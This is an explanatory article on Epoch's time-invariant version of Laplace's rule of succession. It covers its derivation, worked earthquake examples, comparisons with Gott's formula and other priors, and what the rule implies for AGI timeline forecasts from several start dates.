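# Epoch's time-invariant version of Laplace's rule and what it implies for AGI forecasts

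## Laplace's rule and why its answer depends on the unit of time

The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule is a formula for estimating how likely an event is to happen in a coming period, given only how often it has happened so far. Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil published it on 15 July 2022 in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, an article for Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They offered it to forecasters who want a quick number and know little else about the question. The formula fixes a flaw in the much older Laplace's rule of succession, which gives different answers depending on whether the forecaster counts in years, months or days.

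Sevilla credits Anson Ho with pointing out this fault and inspiring the article. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, had encountered the same problem when applying Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report, repeated the warning a month before Sevilla and Erdil's article. Their article uses earthquakes as its worked examples and contains no AGI forecast.

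Forecasters call the frequency of past events of some kind a base rate. If a region has had five large earthquakes in a century, its base rate is one every twenty years. Base rates are less useful when an event has happened only a few times or never. For example, Russia and NATO have never had a nuclear exchange, and a raw frequency of zero doesn't help anyone plan for one. Sevilla and Erdil cite the forecasting group Samotsvety, which used Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of such an exchange.

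Starting from a base rate means taking the outside view. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives the example of a team estimating how long it will take to design an academic curriculum. The team takes the inside view if it bases its estimate on the curriculum and the people designing it, and the outside view if it uses the time earlier teams took to design similar ones. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) argued that decision makers rely too much on the inside view, treating their problem as unique and anchoring on their plans, and so end up too optimistic. Epoch AI likewise divides AI forecasts into inside-view models, built on detailed data about computing power and algorithms, and outside-view models, built on broad base rates.

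### Laplace's rule

Suppose a bag holds only green and black marbles, and someone draws a green one and puts it back. Eric Neyman uses this example in *An elegant proof of Laplace’s rule of succession* to point out that we can't work out the chance that the next marble is green without an assumption about the bag. The frequency so far, one out of one, would make the chance 100%, which is too confident after a single draw.

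That assumption is called the prior, and it consists of the probabilities one gives to each possible fraction of green marbles before drawing any. After a draw, fractions that made the result likely become more probable and the others less so, and these revised probabilities are called the posterior. Laplace's prior is uniform, meaning every fraction from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely. Drawing one green marble then makes a bag that is 90% green nine times as probable as a bag that is 10% green. The average fraction over all the possible bags rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and then to 3/4 after a second green marble.

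In general, after S successes in T trials, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at

(S + 1)/(T + 2).

The derivation is short. Let p be the chance of success on each trial, unknown but the same every time. A particular record with S successes and T − S failures has probability p^S × (1 − p)^(T − S). Since all values of p began with equal weight, their weights after the record are proportional to that expression. The chance of success on the next trial is the average of p under the new weights:

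∫ p^(S + 1) (1 − p)^(T − S) dp ÷ ∫ p^S (1 − p)^(T − S) dp = (S + 1)/(T + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Neyman gets the same fraction without an integral by scattering T + 2 points at random on a circle, labelling one random point Z and another P, and colouring the stretch clockwise from Z to P green. The green share of the circle stands for p. Each of the other T points is a trial, and it counts as a success if it is in the green. S successes divide the green stretch into S + 1 of the circle's T + 2 arcs. Since nothing is known about the arcs' lengths, a new point is equally likely to land in any of them, so the chance that it lands in green is (S + 1)/(T + 2).

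The circle also explains the usual shortcut for remembering the rule, which is to add one virtual success and one virtual failure to the data and then take the plain frequency. Z is the virtual success and P is the virtual failure. Because of the virtual success, an event that has never happened still gets a probability above zero. With plenty of data, the two extra trials barely change the estimate. For example, 70 green marbles in 100 draws give 71/102, or 69.6%.

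Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, with a sunrise on every one, and put the odds on another sunrise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, a history of the rule and the disputes over it, suggests that no other statement of Laplace's has drawn as much ridicule. Those who ridicule it often overlook that Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for a person who understands what governs the days and seasons. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability in 1764, had already used the sunrise in a similar way, imagining a person newly arrived in the world with nothing but repetition to go on. He left the first sunrise out of the count because it showed only that sunrises were possible.

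So Laplace already treated the rule as a measure of what repetition alone can support, which anyone who knows more should set aside. It still has that role. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, describe it as the oldest Bayesian account, after Bayes's own, of generalising from repeated instances.

### Several trials in a row

Forecasters usually care about more than the next trial. To find the chance of no success over a longer stretch, one applies the rule repeatedly and multiplies, adding each new failure to the record along the way. The chance that the first new trial fails is 1 − (S + 1)/(T + 2). If it does fail, the record is one trial longer, and the chance that the second fails is 1 − (S + 1)/(T + 3), and so on. When the record contains no successes at all, nearly everything in the product cancels:

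(T + 1)/(T + 2) × (T + 2)/(T + 3) × … × (T + t)/(T + t + 1) = (T + 1)/(T + t + 1).

After ten failures, the chance of ten more is 11/21, or about 52%. Each further failure is evidence that successes are rare, so it raises the chance that the next trial will fail too. Raising the first factor to the power t skips this updating and gives only (11/12)^10, or about 42%.

In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad derived the same expression for an urn of N balls. If every possible mix of colours is equally likely at the start, and the first n balls drawn without replacement are all black, the chance that all N are black is (n + 1)/(N + 1). Zabell reports that Broad's contemporaries saw this as a serious setback for attempts to justify general laws by probability, because the chance stays small until one has drawn a good part of the urn. For a forecaster, this means that the chance of seeing only failures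 falls as the horizon lengthens. After ten failures, the chance of ten more is about even, but the chance of a thousand more is only about 1% (11/1011).

### The two seismologists

A stretch of time doesn't divide naturally into trials, as a series of coin tosses or surgical operations does. Sevilla and Erdil illustrate the problem this causes with an invented region, Exampletopia, where seismographs have recorded no earthquake for a decade. The architects' guild wants to know the chance of another decade without one.

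Ada, the chief seismologist, and her assistant Byron have recorded no earthquakes in a decade, and both use Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of one in the next decade. Ada treats the decade as one trial. After one trial without a success, the rule gives a 1/3 chance of success in the next, so her estimate is 33%. Byron treats each year as a trial, so he has ten trials without a success. He calculates the chance of ten more quiet years as 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, which makes the chance of an earthquake 10/21, or about 48%.

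There is also no reason to prefer decades or years as the unit of time. If the seismologists divide the decade into N equal trials, the chance of a second quiet decade is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which falls towards 1/2 as N grows. The table's rows for months and days use larger values of N in this formula.

| Length of one trial | Trials in a decade (N) | Chance of a quiet decade before any data | Chance of another after one quiet decade |
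|---|---|---|---|
| Decade | 1 | 1/2 (50%) | 2/3 (66.7%) |
| Year | 10 | 1/11 (9.1%) | 11/21 (52.4%) |
| Month | 120 | 1/121 (0.8%) | 121/241 (50.2%) |
| Day | 3,652 | 1/3,653 (0.03%) | 3,653/7,305 (50.0%) |

The third column explains the fourth. Ada and Byron both say they start from a uniform prior, but Ada thinks every value for the chance of an earthquake *per decade* is equally likely, while Byron thinks this of the chance *per year*. Byron's prior implies much more frequent earthquakes. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of a decade without an earthquake is (1 − p)^10, which is small for most values of p. For example, it is only 11% when the yearly chance is 20%. Before looking at any data, Ada thinks there is a 50% chance that Exampletopia's decades are more likely than not to pass without an earthquake, while Byron puts that at about 7%.

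Averaging over all the possible values, Ada gives a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, and Byron gives it 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11. The problem comes from the first factor in Byron's product, because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, whatever the trial is. A seismologist who counts in days must therefore believe there is a 50% chance of an earthquake on the first day of observation.

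The dependence on the unit of time is a modern case of an old objection to the uniform prior. That prior rests on the principle of indifference, under which one treats alternatives as equally likely when one knows nothing that favours any of them. Zabell calls this principle the rule's Achilles heel. George Boole and Johannes von Kries attacked it in the nineteenth century, and John Maynard Keynes later asked whether people who know no Arabic should give even odds to every statement in Arabic. Zabell argues more generally that the principle contradicts itself whenever one can break a complex statement into simpler ones. For example, "no earthquake this decade" breaks into ten statements about single years, and one cannot be indifferent about both the decade and each year in the way the rule requires.

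Using smaller units of time still leaves the choice of unit arbitrary, though the values in the last column of the table do converge. *Survival Times and Probabilities*, a note on how long a web service is likely to last, raises the same problem with units. It adds that multiplying probabilities trial by trial works only for whole numbers of trials, so a forecaster counting in days cannot calculate the probability for 1.618 days. Instead of counting trials, Sevilla and Erdil put the prior on the rate of events per unit of time, in a form that stays the same when the unit changes. This gives their formula for the chance of no success, (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1), where T and t are now lengths of time.

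### When the unit matters

The choice of unit matters most when there is no track record, because the forecast then depends entirely on the prior. Davidson used Laplace's rule to calculate the chance of at least one success in the first ten years of an effort, before any results are known. The chance is 83% if a trial lasts two years, 91% if it lasts one year and 99% if it lasts a month. Shortening the trial from two years to a month therefore cuts the chance of ten years of failure from one in six to less than one in a hundred.

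In the Exampletopia example, a decade of data narrows the range of answers to between 50% and 67%. A century of data nearly eliminates it. If Ada and Byron had a hundred quiet years of readings, the chance of a quiet next decade would be 11/12, or 91.7%, with decades as trials, and 101/111, or 91.0%, with years. Even shorter units would lower it only to 90.9%. The choice of unit matters little when the record contains many trials even on the coarsest unit anyone might reasonably pick, because the two virtual trials are then a minor correction, whereas they outnumber the data when the record contains only one trial.

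The choice of time unit also matters less when the record contains successes. Entropic Thoughts' *Laws of Succession* gives the example of a coin that has landed on heads four times in the past year. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of no heads in the coming week is 90.7% if someone tosses the coin weekly, 90.8% if daily and 90.9% if every minute. These differences are negligible for a forecaster, partly because one week is short compared with a year of data.

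Sevilla and Erdil suggest that Laplace's rule and their own formula should give similar results beyond a rough threshold of three successes. If Exampletopia's ten years of readings had contained three earthquakes, each in a different year, Laplace's rule would give a 5.5% chance of no earthquake in the next decade with yearly trials and 6.2% with monthly ones, and the architects would reinforce their buildings in both cases.

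## How the time-invariant rule is derived

Sevilla and Erdil derive their formula by the same steps as Laplace's rule, but they replace the unknown chance of success per trial with an unknown rate of events.

### From an unknown rate to a forecast

Suppose earthquakes strike a region at an average rate of λ per year, the rate never changes, and one earthquake makes the next neither more nor less likely. Mathematicians call this a Poisson process. The chance of t years without an earthquake is then e^(−λt). With one earthquake every twenty years on average, λ is 0.05 and the chance of a quiet decade is e^(−0.5), or 61%. The chance of exactly S earthquakes in T years is

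(λT)^S × e^(−λT) ÷ S!

Rates and times appear only as products, so the answer is the same in years as in days.

The forecaster doesn't know λ and needs a prior for it. Sevilla and Erdil require the prior to keep its form when the unit of time changes. Let f be the forecaster's prior density for the rate, whatever the unit. If the rate is μ per month, it is 12μ per year. Someone who starts in years and then converts to months gets the density 12f(12μ), while someone who works in months throughout has f(μ). The two densities agree only if 12f(12μ) = f(μ). The same must hold for every conversion factor c, so cf(cμ) = f(μ), and setting μ to 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c. The prior is therefore proportional to 1/λ.

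This scale-invariant prior gives equal weight to equal ratios, so the rate is as likely to fall between one event per century and one per decade as between one per decade and one per year. Jaynes (1968) argued for this prior in almost the same way in *Prior Probabilities*, using two observers whose watches run at different speeds. If neither knows anything about the time scale of the process, they are in the same state of knowledge and should have the same prior, which is only possible if it is proportional to 1/λ.

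The weights add up to infinity because there are infinitely many orders of magnitude above and below any given rate. This makes the prior improper, meaning that it isn't a true probability distribution, but Bayes's rule can still turn it into one once there are data. Jaynes defended it as an idealisation. He accepted that nobody is ignorant over a range from the size of an atom to that of a galaxy, but argued that the reasoning still holds within the range where people are ignorant.

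To update, multiply the prior by the probability of the record and drop the constants:

1/λ × λ^S × e^(−λT) = λ^(S − 1) × e^(−λT).

Scaled so that its total is 1, this is the gamma distribution Gamma(S, T), whose average is S/T, the raw frequency of events. The chance of no event in the next t years is the average of e^(−λt) over this posterior:

∫ e^(−λt) × [T^S/Γ(S)] × λ^(S − 1) × e^(−λT) dλ = T^S/(T + t)^S = (1 + t/T)^(−S),

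with the integral running from 0 to infinity. Γ(S) is the constant that makes the posterior total 1, equal to (S − 1)! for whole numbers. The two exponentials combine into e^(−λ(T + t)), which replaces T by T + t in the standard gamma integral, and Γ(S) cancels.

For a region with five earthquakes in the past century, the formula gives a probability of 1.1^(−5), or 62%, that there will be no earthquakes in the next decade. This is slightly higher than the 61% for a region whose rate is known to be one every twenty years, because the true rate might be lower than the recorded rate.

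### The virtual success

With no events on record, S is zero and the formula gives a probability of 1 that none will happen. After a single quiet minute, a forecaster would be certain that no earthquake will ever happen. This happens because the prior puts infinite weight on rates near zero. A quiet record makes high rates unlikely, but it is almost as likely at a rate of one event in a million years as at one in a billion, so the weight near zero is still infinite after the update.

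The same thing happens in physics. *Inferring the intensity of Poisson processes*, which uses the search for gravitational-wave bursts as its case study, finds that the 1/λ prior diverges for rare events and tries cutting it off at a lowest allowed rate. The truncated priors still pulled the estimate towards zero when zero or one event was observed, but the result was more robust with five events. The statistician Harold Jeffreys, who recommended 1/λ for Poisson rates, overlooked the case of a zero count, according to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008).

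Sevilla and Erdil's repair is to add one virtual success. An extra event multiplies the posterior by λ, which cancels the 1/λ and leaves e^(−λT), a curve with a finite area. The chance of no event in the next t years becomes

(1 + t/T)^(−1) = T/(T + t).

After a decade without the event, the probability of another decade without it is 1/2. More generally, the median further wait for the first event equals the time already spent waiting. The average further wait is infinite, as *Survival Times and Probabilities* notes of the same formula, because very long waits remain fairly likely. For example, there is a 10% chance that the further wait will be at least nine times the time already spent waiting.

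If forecasters added the virtual success only when the count was zero, they would make the same forecast after no events as after one. Sevilla and Erdil therefore recommend always adding it, which gives the time-invariant rule, (1 + t/T)^(−(S + 1)). They accept that this makes forecasts of success aggressive, though no more so than Laplace's rule does.

Jaynes's account of Laplace's prior suggests that the virtual success represents the knowledge that the event can happen. For repeated trials, his argument from ignorance leads to a prior proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which also fails when there are no successes. Updating it on one success and one failure gives Laplace's uniform prior. Jaynes therefore thought the uniform prior suited someone who already knows that both outcomes are physically possible.

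### Two other routes to the same answer

Sevilla and Erdil support the zero-success formula with two further derivations. Eric Neyman suggested the simpler one, which is to apply Laplace's rule with ever shorter trials. Take the observation period as the unit of time, so that T = 1, and divide it into N trials, all failures. The chance that the next Nt trials also fail is

(N + 1)/(1 + N(1 + t)),

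which approaches 1/(1 + t) as N grows. With t = 1 this is the series of answers that the two seismologists of Exampletopia could have given, falling towards 1/2. The article prints the denominator as 2 + N(1 + t), which is one too many, but the slip makes no difference in the limit. Entropic Thoughts gives the corresponding limit for any number of successes, and its exponent is −(S + 1), so the "+1" comes straight from Laplace.

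The other derivation borrows from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program able to reproduce the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Sevilla and Erdil keep only programs that print k zeros (moments without success) and then ones forever. Under a standard way of encoding k in binary, such a program has a weight of about 1/k². After N zeros, the chance of at least fN more is the total weight of programs with k beyond (1 + f)N divided by the total weight of those with k beyond N, which comes to 1/(1 + f). They assume a one will eventually appear. Without that assumption, the program that prints zeros forever would gain more and more weight.

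This second derivation supports the rule less strongly than it seems to, because the result depends on the encoding. A code that uses fewer bits for large numbers can give weights of about 1/(k × (log k)²). With those weights, the chance of a thousand more zeros after the first thousand is log 1000/log 2000, or about 91%, compared with 50% under the article's code.

### Gott's formula and its critics

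The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published an equivalent formula in 1993 for predicting how long things last. If something has existed for a time T, Gott puts the chance that it will last at least another t at 1/(1 + t/T). He reasoned that an observer with no special place in the thing's lifetime is equally likely to arrive at any point in it. He had tried the idea when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969. The wall was eight years old, and he gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years; it fell 20 years later.

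Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, objected that the argument works only for an observer who doesn't know the age. Half the people at a party may be in the first half of their lives, but a guest who learns that the host is turning 50 shouldn't conclude that the host has an even chance of reaching 100. For each of six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog wouldn't live to twice its age. Gott declined, replying that his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole sample. All six dogs had died by the time of a follow-up paper, Caves (2008), and Caves would have won every bet.

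The dispute bears on the virtual success. In a Bayesian derivation that Gott endorsed, the prior on the total duration D is proportional to 1/D, and the assumption that the observer arrives at a random moment adds another factor of 1/D. Caves rejects the second factor because finding something still in progress at a known age only rules out shorter durations. Without that factor, Gott's formula needs a prior proportional to 1/D². A prior of 1/λ on the rate implies a prior of 1/D on the duration, and the virtual success changes this to 1/D², so it has the same effect as the factor Caves rejects. Sevilla and Erdil observe in a note that the extra success has the same effect as assuming that the observer is equally likely to look at any time.

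Caves accepts the formula for a process with no identifiable time scale, but objects to using it for dogs, people and institutions, whose usual lifespans we roughly know. Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, also fault details of Gott's argument but defend its main idea, that in many circumstances a greater age makes a longer future more likely. This is true of a Poisson process with an unknown rate, because each year without an event is evidence that the rate is low. If we knew the rate, as we do for a familiar radioactive atom, age would not change our forecast.

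### Does changing units settle the exponent?

Requiring forecasts to be independent of units leads to 1/λ only if the prior has to match exactly after a conversion. An improper prior has no fixed total, so multiplying it by a constant changes no forecast. If the prior is λ^a, changing the unit multiplies it by a constant, which cancels in the update. For any a that gives a proper posterior, the chance of no event is (1 + t/T)^(−(S + a + 1)), which depends on time only through the ratio t/T and so is the same in any unit. The table applies this formula to three common priors, with a horizon as long as the observation period.

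| Prior on the rate | Exponent | No event, if S = 0 | No event, if S = 1 | No event, if S = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/λ (scale-invariant) | −S | 100% (unusable) | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1/√λ (Jeffreys) | −(S + 1/2) | 71% | 35% | 8.8% |
| Constant (flat) | −(S + 1) | 50% | 25% | 6.3% |

The time-invariant rule is the last row. Adding a virtual success to the scale-invariant prior is equivalent to using a flat prior on the rate, under which a rate between 1 and 10 events a year is ten times as likely as one between 0.1 and 1. *Survival Times and Probabilities* derives the zero-success formula from a flat prior without a virtual success, and it too stresses that the result doesn't depend on the unit of time. Laplace's rule gives the same result in Neyman's limit because, when trials are very short, the chance of success per trial is nearly proportional to the rate, so a uniform prior on that chance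 becomes a flat prior on the rate.

Statisticians have disagreed about whether such arguments determine a prior exactly. Hartigan (1964), in *Invariant Prior Distributions*, concluded that they rarely do. *On Probabilistic Parametric Inference* (2008) argues that the principle Hartigan used does fix the prior. Even if it does, the prior for a rate λ would be 1/λ, which is unusable before any event has occurred, so the choice between half a virtual success and a whole one needs some other justification.

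Maxwell (2011), in *Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter*, compared the priors by checking how often their intervals contained the true value, for average counts from 0.1 to 75. Under all three priors, nominal 95% intervals contained it close to 95% of the time on average, but the worst case was 82% for the flat prior, 87% for 1/λ and 90% for 1/√λ. The flat prior did worst when the true average was small, as it is when forecasting a rare event. Maxwell tested estimates of the rate, so the results don't directly show which exponent forecasts best, but they give no reason to prefer a whole virtual success to a half. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The selection of prior distributions by formal rules*, reviewed default priors and warned that trusting any of them is dangerous when samples are small.

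### Fixed and variable observation periods

The count S also depends on how the forecaster chose the observation period. If the forecaster uses records from a seismograph that has run since 1950, the period is fixed and every earthquake since then counts. But often the record begins with the first known event. Sevilla and Erdil give the example of pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population. Wikipedia lists three, starting with the Antonine Plague in the second century, and nobody knows how much earlier such a pandemic would have been recorded.

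A period that starts at the first success always contains it, so that success is not evidence about the rate. Sevilla and Erdil call this a variable period and leave the first success out of the count. Adding the virtual success brings the count back to S, so the exponent is −S. If the Antonine Plague began in 165, the chance of another such pandemic within a century of 2022 is 1 − (1 + 100/1857)^(−3), or about 15%. Counting the first pandemic as well would raise the chance to 19%.

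### Earthquakes in Chile

Sevilla and Erdil test the rule on earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. They ask in mid-2022 how likely one is before 2030, 7.5 years later. A forecaster who knows only about the latest one, in September 2015, has one success in a variable period of roughly seven years. The chance of another is 1 − 1/(1 + 7.5/7), or 51.7%.

Sevilla and Erdil then add the earthquakes of April 2014 and February 2010 and work from first principles. The gaps, rounded to whole years, are four years, one year and the seven years since 2015. Their joint likelihood is λe^(−4λ) × λe^(−λ) × e^(−7λ), and multiplying by the 1/λ prior gives λe^(−12λ). The chance of no earthquake is then (12/19.5)², which the article gives as 37.8%. Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 24%. They attribute the difference to the weight that the scale-invariant prior puts on low rates.

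But this calculation leaves out the virtual success. Epoch's summary table lists an exponent of −3 for three successes in a variable period, and (12/19.5)³ is 23.3%, almost the same as Laplace's rule. Epoch's explanation of the gap is correct for the bare 1/λ prior, but the recommended rule adds a success that removes nearly all of the gap. Epoch's calculation for the longer record, which goes back to 1906 and contains 14 earthquakes, also leaves out the virtual success. The table below compares Epoch's probabilities of no earthquake before 2030 with those from the recommended exponent.

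| Record begins | Earthquakes | Article's calculation | Recommended exponent | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 48.3% | 48.3% | not given |
| 2010 | 3 | 37.8% | 23.3% | 24% (monthly trials) |
| 1906 | 14 | 44.4% | 41.8% | 39.5% (yearly trials) |

### The authors' caveats

One of Sevilla and Erdil's three caveats is that Laplace's rule should do nearly as well beyond about three successes. The Chilean example fits this threshold only if the virtual success is included. Without the virtual success, the two methods still differ by 14 percentage points at three earthquakes.

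Epoch also advises against using the rule when the observation period is much shorter than the forecast horizon. After one month without an earthquake, for example, the rule gives a 1/121 chance of ten more years without one, so a forecaster would be 99% sure of an earthquake within that time.

Finally, the rule uses only the count and the times. The virtual success makes low rates unlikely by assumption, so the rule performs worst when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short. A long enough record outweighs the assumption. Until then, Sevilla and Erdil recommend using background knowledge to choose a better prior, as Davidson does by setting the first-trial probability from comparable cases.

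## What the rule gives for AGI

Sevilla and Erdil's article gives no estimate for AGI, and nobody else appears to have published one using their formula. Published AGI estimates of this kind use Laplace's rule itself or Davidson's modification of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of forecasting methods, describes Davidson's framework as mainly useful for checking inside-view models, which may all share the same errors. The time-invariant rule can serve as a cruder check of the same kind, since it needs only a start date and a horizon.

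### Counting from 1956

After T years without a success, the rule gives a probability of t/(T + t) for at least one in the next t years. Davidson counts from the Dartmouth workshop in the summer of 1956, usually taken as the start of AI research. Its organisers proposed that ten people spend two months working out how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves, so AGI was already the aim.

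When Sevilla and Erdil published their formula in mid-2022, T was 66 years. The chance of AGI by mid-2036, 14 years later, was therefore 14/80, or 17.5%. The same calculation gives 10.8% by mid-2030, 29.8% by mid-2050 and 54.2% by mid-2100. The chance reaches 50% in 2088, which is the median date.

Published figures from Laplace's rule are close to these. Epoch AI's guide to Davidson's report gives a 1/67 chance of AGI in 2022, or 1.5%. In a later article, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson counts 66 years of failure and gets a 1/68 chance for the next year and an even chance within 67 years. Davidson's report uses Laplace's rule to calculate a 20% chance by 2036. This is higher than 17.5% only because the forecast starts earlier, at the end of 2020. The time-invariant rule also gives 20% from that date.

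### Years or days

After 66 years of failure to build AGI, the choice of time unit hardly changes the forecast. Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives a 14/81, or 17.3%, chance of AGI by 2036, and the time-invariant rule gives 17.5%.

People had noticed this before Sevilla and Erdil's article. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a talk to Stanford students, Buck Shlegeris (2020) used Laplace's rule to estimate a chance of around 40% that AGI would arrive within fifty years. The time-invariant rule gives 45% after sixty years of failure. When a student objected that the yearly trial was arbitrary, Shlegeris replied that the answer approaches a limit as trials get shorter. Another student pointed out that this was a Poisson process.

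A year later, in a comment on Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), the forecaster Nuño Sempere calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 using both yearly and daily trials. Assuming no AGI before 2028, Sempere got 10.4% with yearly trials and 10.2% with daily ones. Part of the gap arises because the yearly calculation covers eight years and the daily one about seven and three-quarters. Sempere also used the same chance of failure for every future trial, instead of updating it after each further failure. The time-invariant rule gives 8/80, or 10%, for the full eight years.

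Sempere argued that this was close to Davidson's estimate of 8% by 2036. Davidson replied that the 8% assumed no AGI by the end of 2020, and that assuming none by the end of 2028 would lower it to about 4%. Davidson agreed that the unit no longer made much difference, but noted that this happens only after so much time has passed that Laplace's rule would have predicted AGI already. In 1956 the yearly version would have put the chance of 66 years without AGI at 1 in 67, and the daily version at about 1 in 24,000. The two versions give similar forecasts for 2036 only because AGI has not arrived for so long, which was very unlikely under both priors.

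### What changes the answer

The size of the virtual success matters more than the unit. Changing units doesn't settle whether to add a whole success or half of one, as under the Jeffreys prior. With half a success, the exponent is −1/2 and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 17.5% to 9.2%. The median moves from 2088 to 2220, because the chance reaches 50% only after a further wait three times as long as the wait so far.

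The start date matters even more. Epoch AI suggests 1945, when the first digital computer was built, as a reasonable alternative to 1956, and Davidson tests a late start in 2000. Someone who thinks serious progress began with deep learning might choose 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The table applies the rule to each start date as of mid-2022.

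| Start date | Years without AGI | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2036, half a virtual success | Median year, whole virtual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 77 | 15.4% | 8.0% | 2099 |
| 1956 | 66 | 17.5% | 9.2% | 2088 |
| 2000 | 22 | 38.9% | 21.8% | 2044 |
| 2012 | 10 | 58.3% | 35.5% | 2032 |

The 2012 row uses ten years of evidence to forecast the next fourteen, which fits poorly with Sevilla and Erdil's warning about short records. It also weakens the claim to be taking the outside view, because a forecaster who picks 2012 on the grounds that AI has improved so quickly since then is using knowledge of how AI works. That knowledge accounts for most of the increase in the forecast from 17.5% to 58.3%.

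*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting the count when the event became much more likely than before. This is easy for the collapse of the Gherkin, an office tower in London, because a building can't collapse before it exists. When there is no clear date, as with AGI, Davidson advises trying several plausible dates and averaging the results. The four dates in the table give an average probability of 32.5% for AGI by 2036, but leaving out 2012 lowers the average to 23.9%, so the forecaster still has to decide which dates are plausible.

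Much earlier start dates lower the probability. Epoch AI considers the argument that people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. Counting from the year 1 would give only a 0.7% chance of AGI by 2036, but this treats a year in Roman times as being as good an opportunity to build AGI as 2021. Davidson addresses this by weighting each year based on the world's population or economic growth at the time, so that ancient years count for little.

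Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years gives recent years more weight than earlier ones, because many more people now work on AI. This changes t/T, whereas converting years into days does not. Shlegeris estimated that counting researcher-years would reduce the median wait from about sixty years to ten or less.

A rough calculation supports that estimate. Davidson assumes that the number of AI researchers will grow by 11% a year until 2036. If total past effort grows at the same rate, it will be 4.3 times as large in mid-2036 as in mid-2022. The time-invariant rule then gives a 77% chance of AGI by 2036 (1 − 1/4.3) and a median wait of under seven years. Davidson also uses researcher-years but treats each 1% increase in the total as one trial, so a year of steady growth adds the same number of trials whenever it happens. With the time-invariant rule, a forecaster no longer has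 to choose between years and days, but still has to choose between years and effort, which makes a much larger difference.

### The receding median

Each year without AGI moves the median date two years later, because the median wait grows by a year and also starts a year later. Counting from 1956, the rule would have given a median of 1996 in mid-1976, 2036 in mid-1996 and 2088 in mid-2022.

The rule's probabilities are consistent, though its forecast may seem to be always wrong and never improve. In mid-2022, the rule gave a 50% chance of AGI by mid-2088. There was a 1/67 chance that AGI would arrive within the first year, which would raise the 50% to 100%. Otherwise, it would fall to 65/132, or 49.2%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average exactly 50%. The small chance that AGI arrives within the year balances the slight delay in the median date in the likely case that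 it doesn't.

### The forecast in December 2026

Assuming AGI has not arrived, T is now about 70.4 years. The chance of AGI within ten years is 12.4%, down from 13.2% in mid-2022, and the median arrival date has moved to 2097. The chance of AGI by any fixed date has also fallen, most steeply for the nearest dates.

| AGI by the middle of | Forecast from mid-2022 | Forecast from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
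| 2030 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 2036 | 17.5% | 12.0% |
| 2050 | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| 2100 | 54.2% | 51.1% |

Whether the assumption holds depends on how AGI is defined. Davidson's demanding definition requires AGI to perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, and to cost no more than paying a human to do it. Shlegeris argues that cost matters because a machine that matched an average person but cost $500,000 an hour to run would barely change the world, while one that cost $10 an hour would change it enormously.

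Statements from 2026 mostly put AGI in the future, though some put it very close. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in January 2026 that AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years at most if the exponential trend continued. In July, Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We are, like, in the singularity now." Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, from June, says AI has reached expert level in many domains but still treats AGI as something to forecast.

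If today's systems already meet a definition of AGI, there is no first AGI left to forecast. For definitions that no system has met, the rule gives the same probability however strict they are, as long as the count starts in the same year. Counting from 1956, it gives a 12.4% chance within ten years both for AI that can do most office work and for AI that outdoes every expert at everything, assuming neither exists yet, even though the easier goal can't come later than the harder one. Epoch AI lists a similar insensitivity to small changes in the definition among the weaknesses of Davidson's framework.

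### Erdil's forecast from economic eras

Erdil has published his own AI forecast in an essay, where he applies the same scale-invariant prior to the lengths of past eras of economic growth rather than to the number of years without AGI. The data come from the economist Robin Hanson, who divided history into eras of foraging, farming and industry, each with much faster growth than the one before. Erdil defines transformative AI as AI that starts another such era.

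The essay measures the length of an era by how many times world output doubled. Foraging lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.5, and industry has lasted about 10 so far. Suppose that eras end at a constant but unknown rate λ per doubling. The two finished eras then have likelihoods λe^(−8.9λ) and λe^(−7.5λ), and the unfinished one e^(−10λ). Multiplying these together with the 1/λ prior gives λe^(−26.4λ), so the chance of no new era within the next d doublings is

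(1 + d/26.4)^(−2).

This gives a 14% chance of a new era within two doublings, the same figure Erdil read off a simulation, and a median of about 11 doublings. At Erdil's rate of about one doubling every twenty years, two doublings take about forty years and 11 take about 220. Counting calendar years from 1956 instead gives a 38% chance of AGI within forty years of 2022. The era forecast is much lower mainly because two doublings are few compared with the 26.4 on record, while forty years is more than half of the 66 years from 1956 to 2022.

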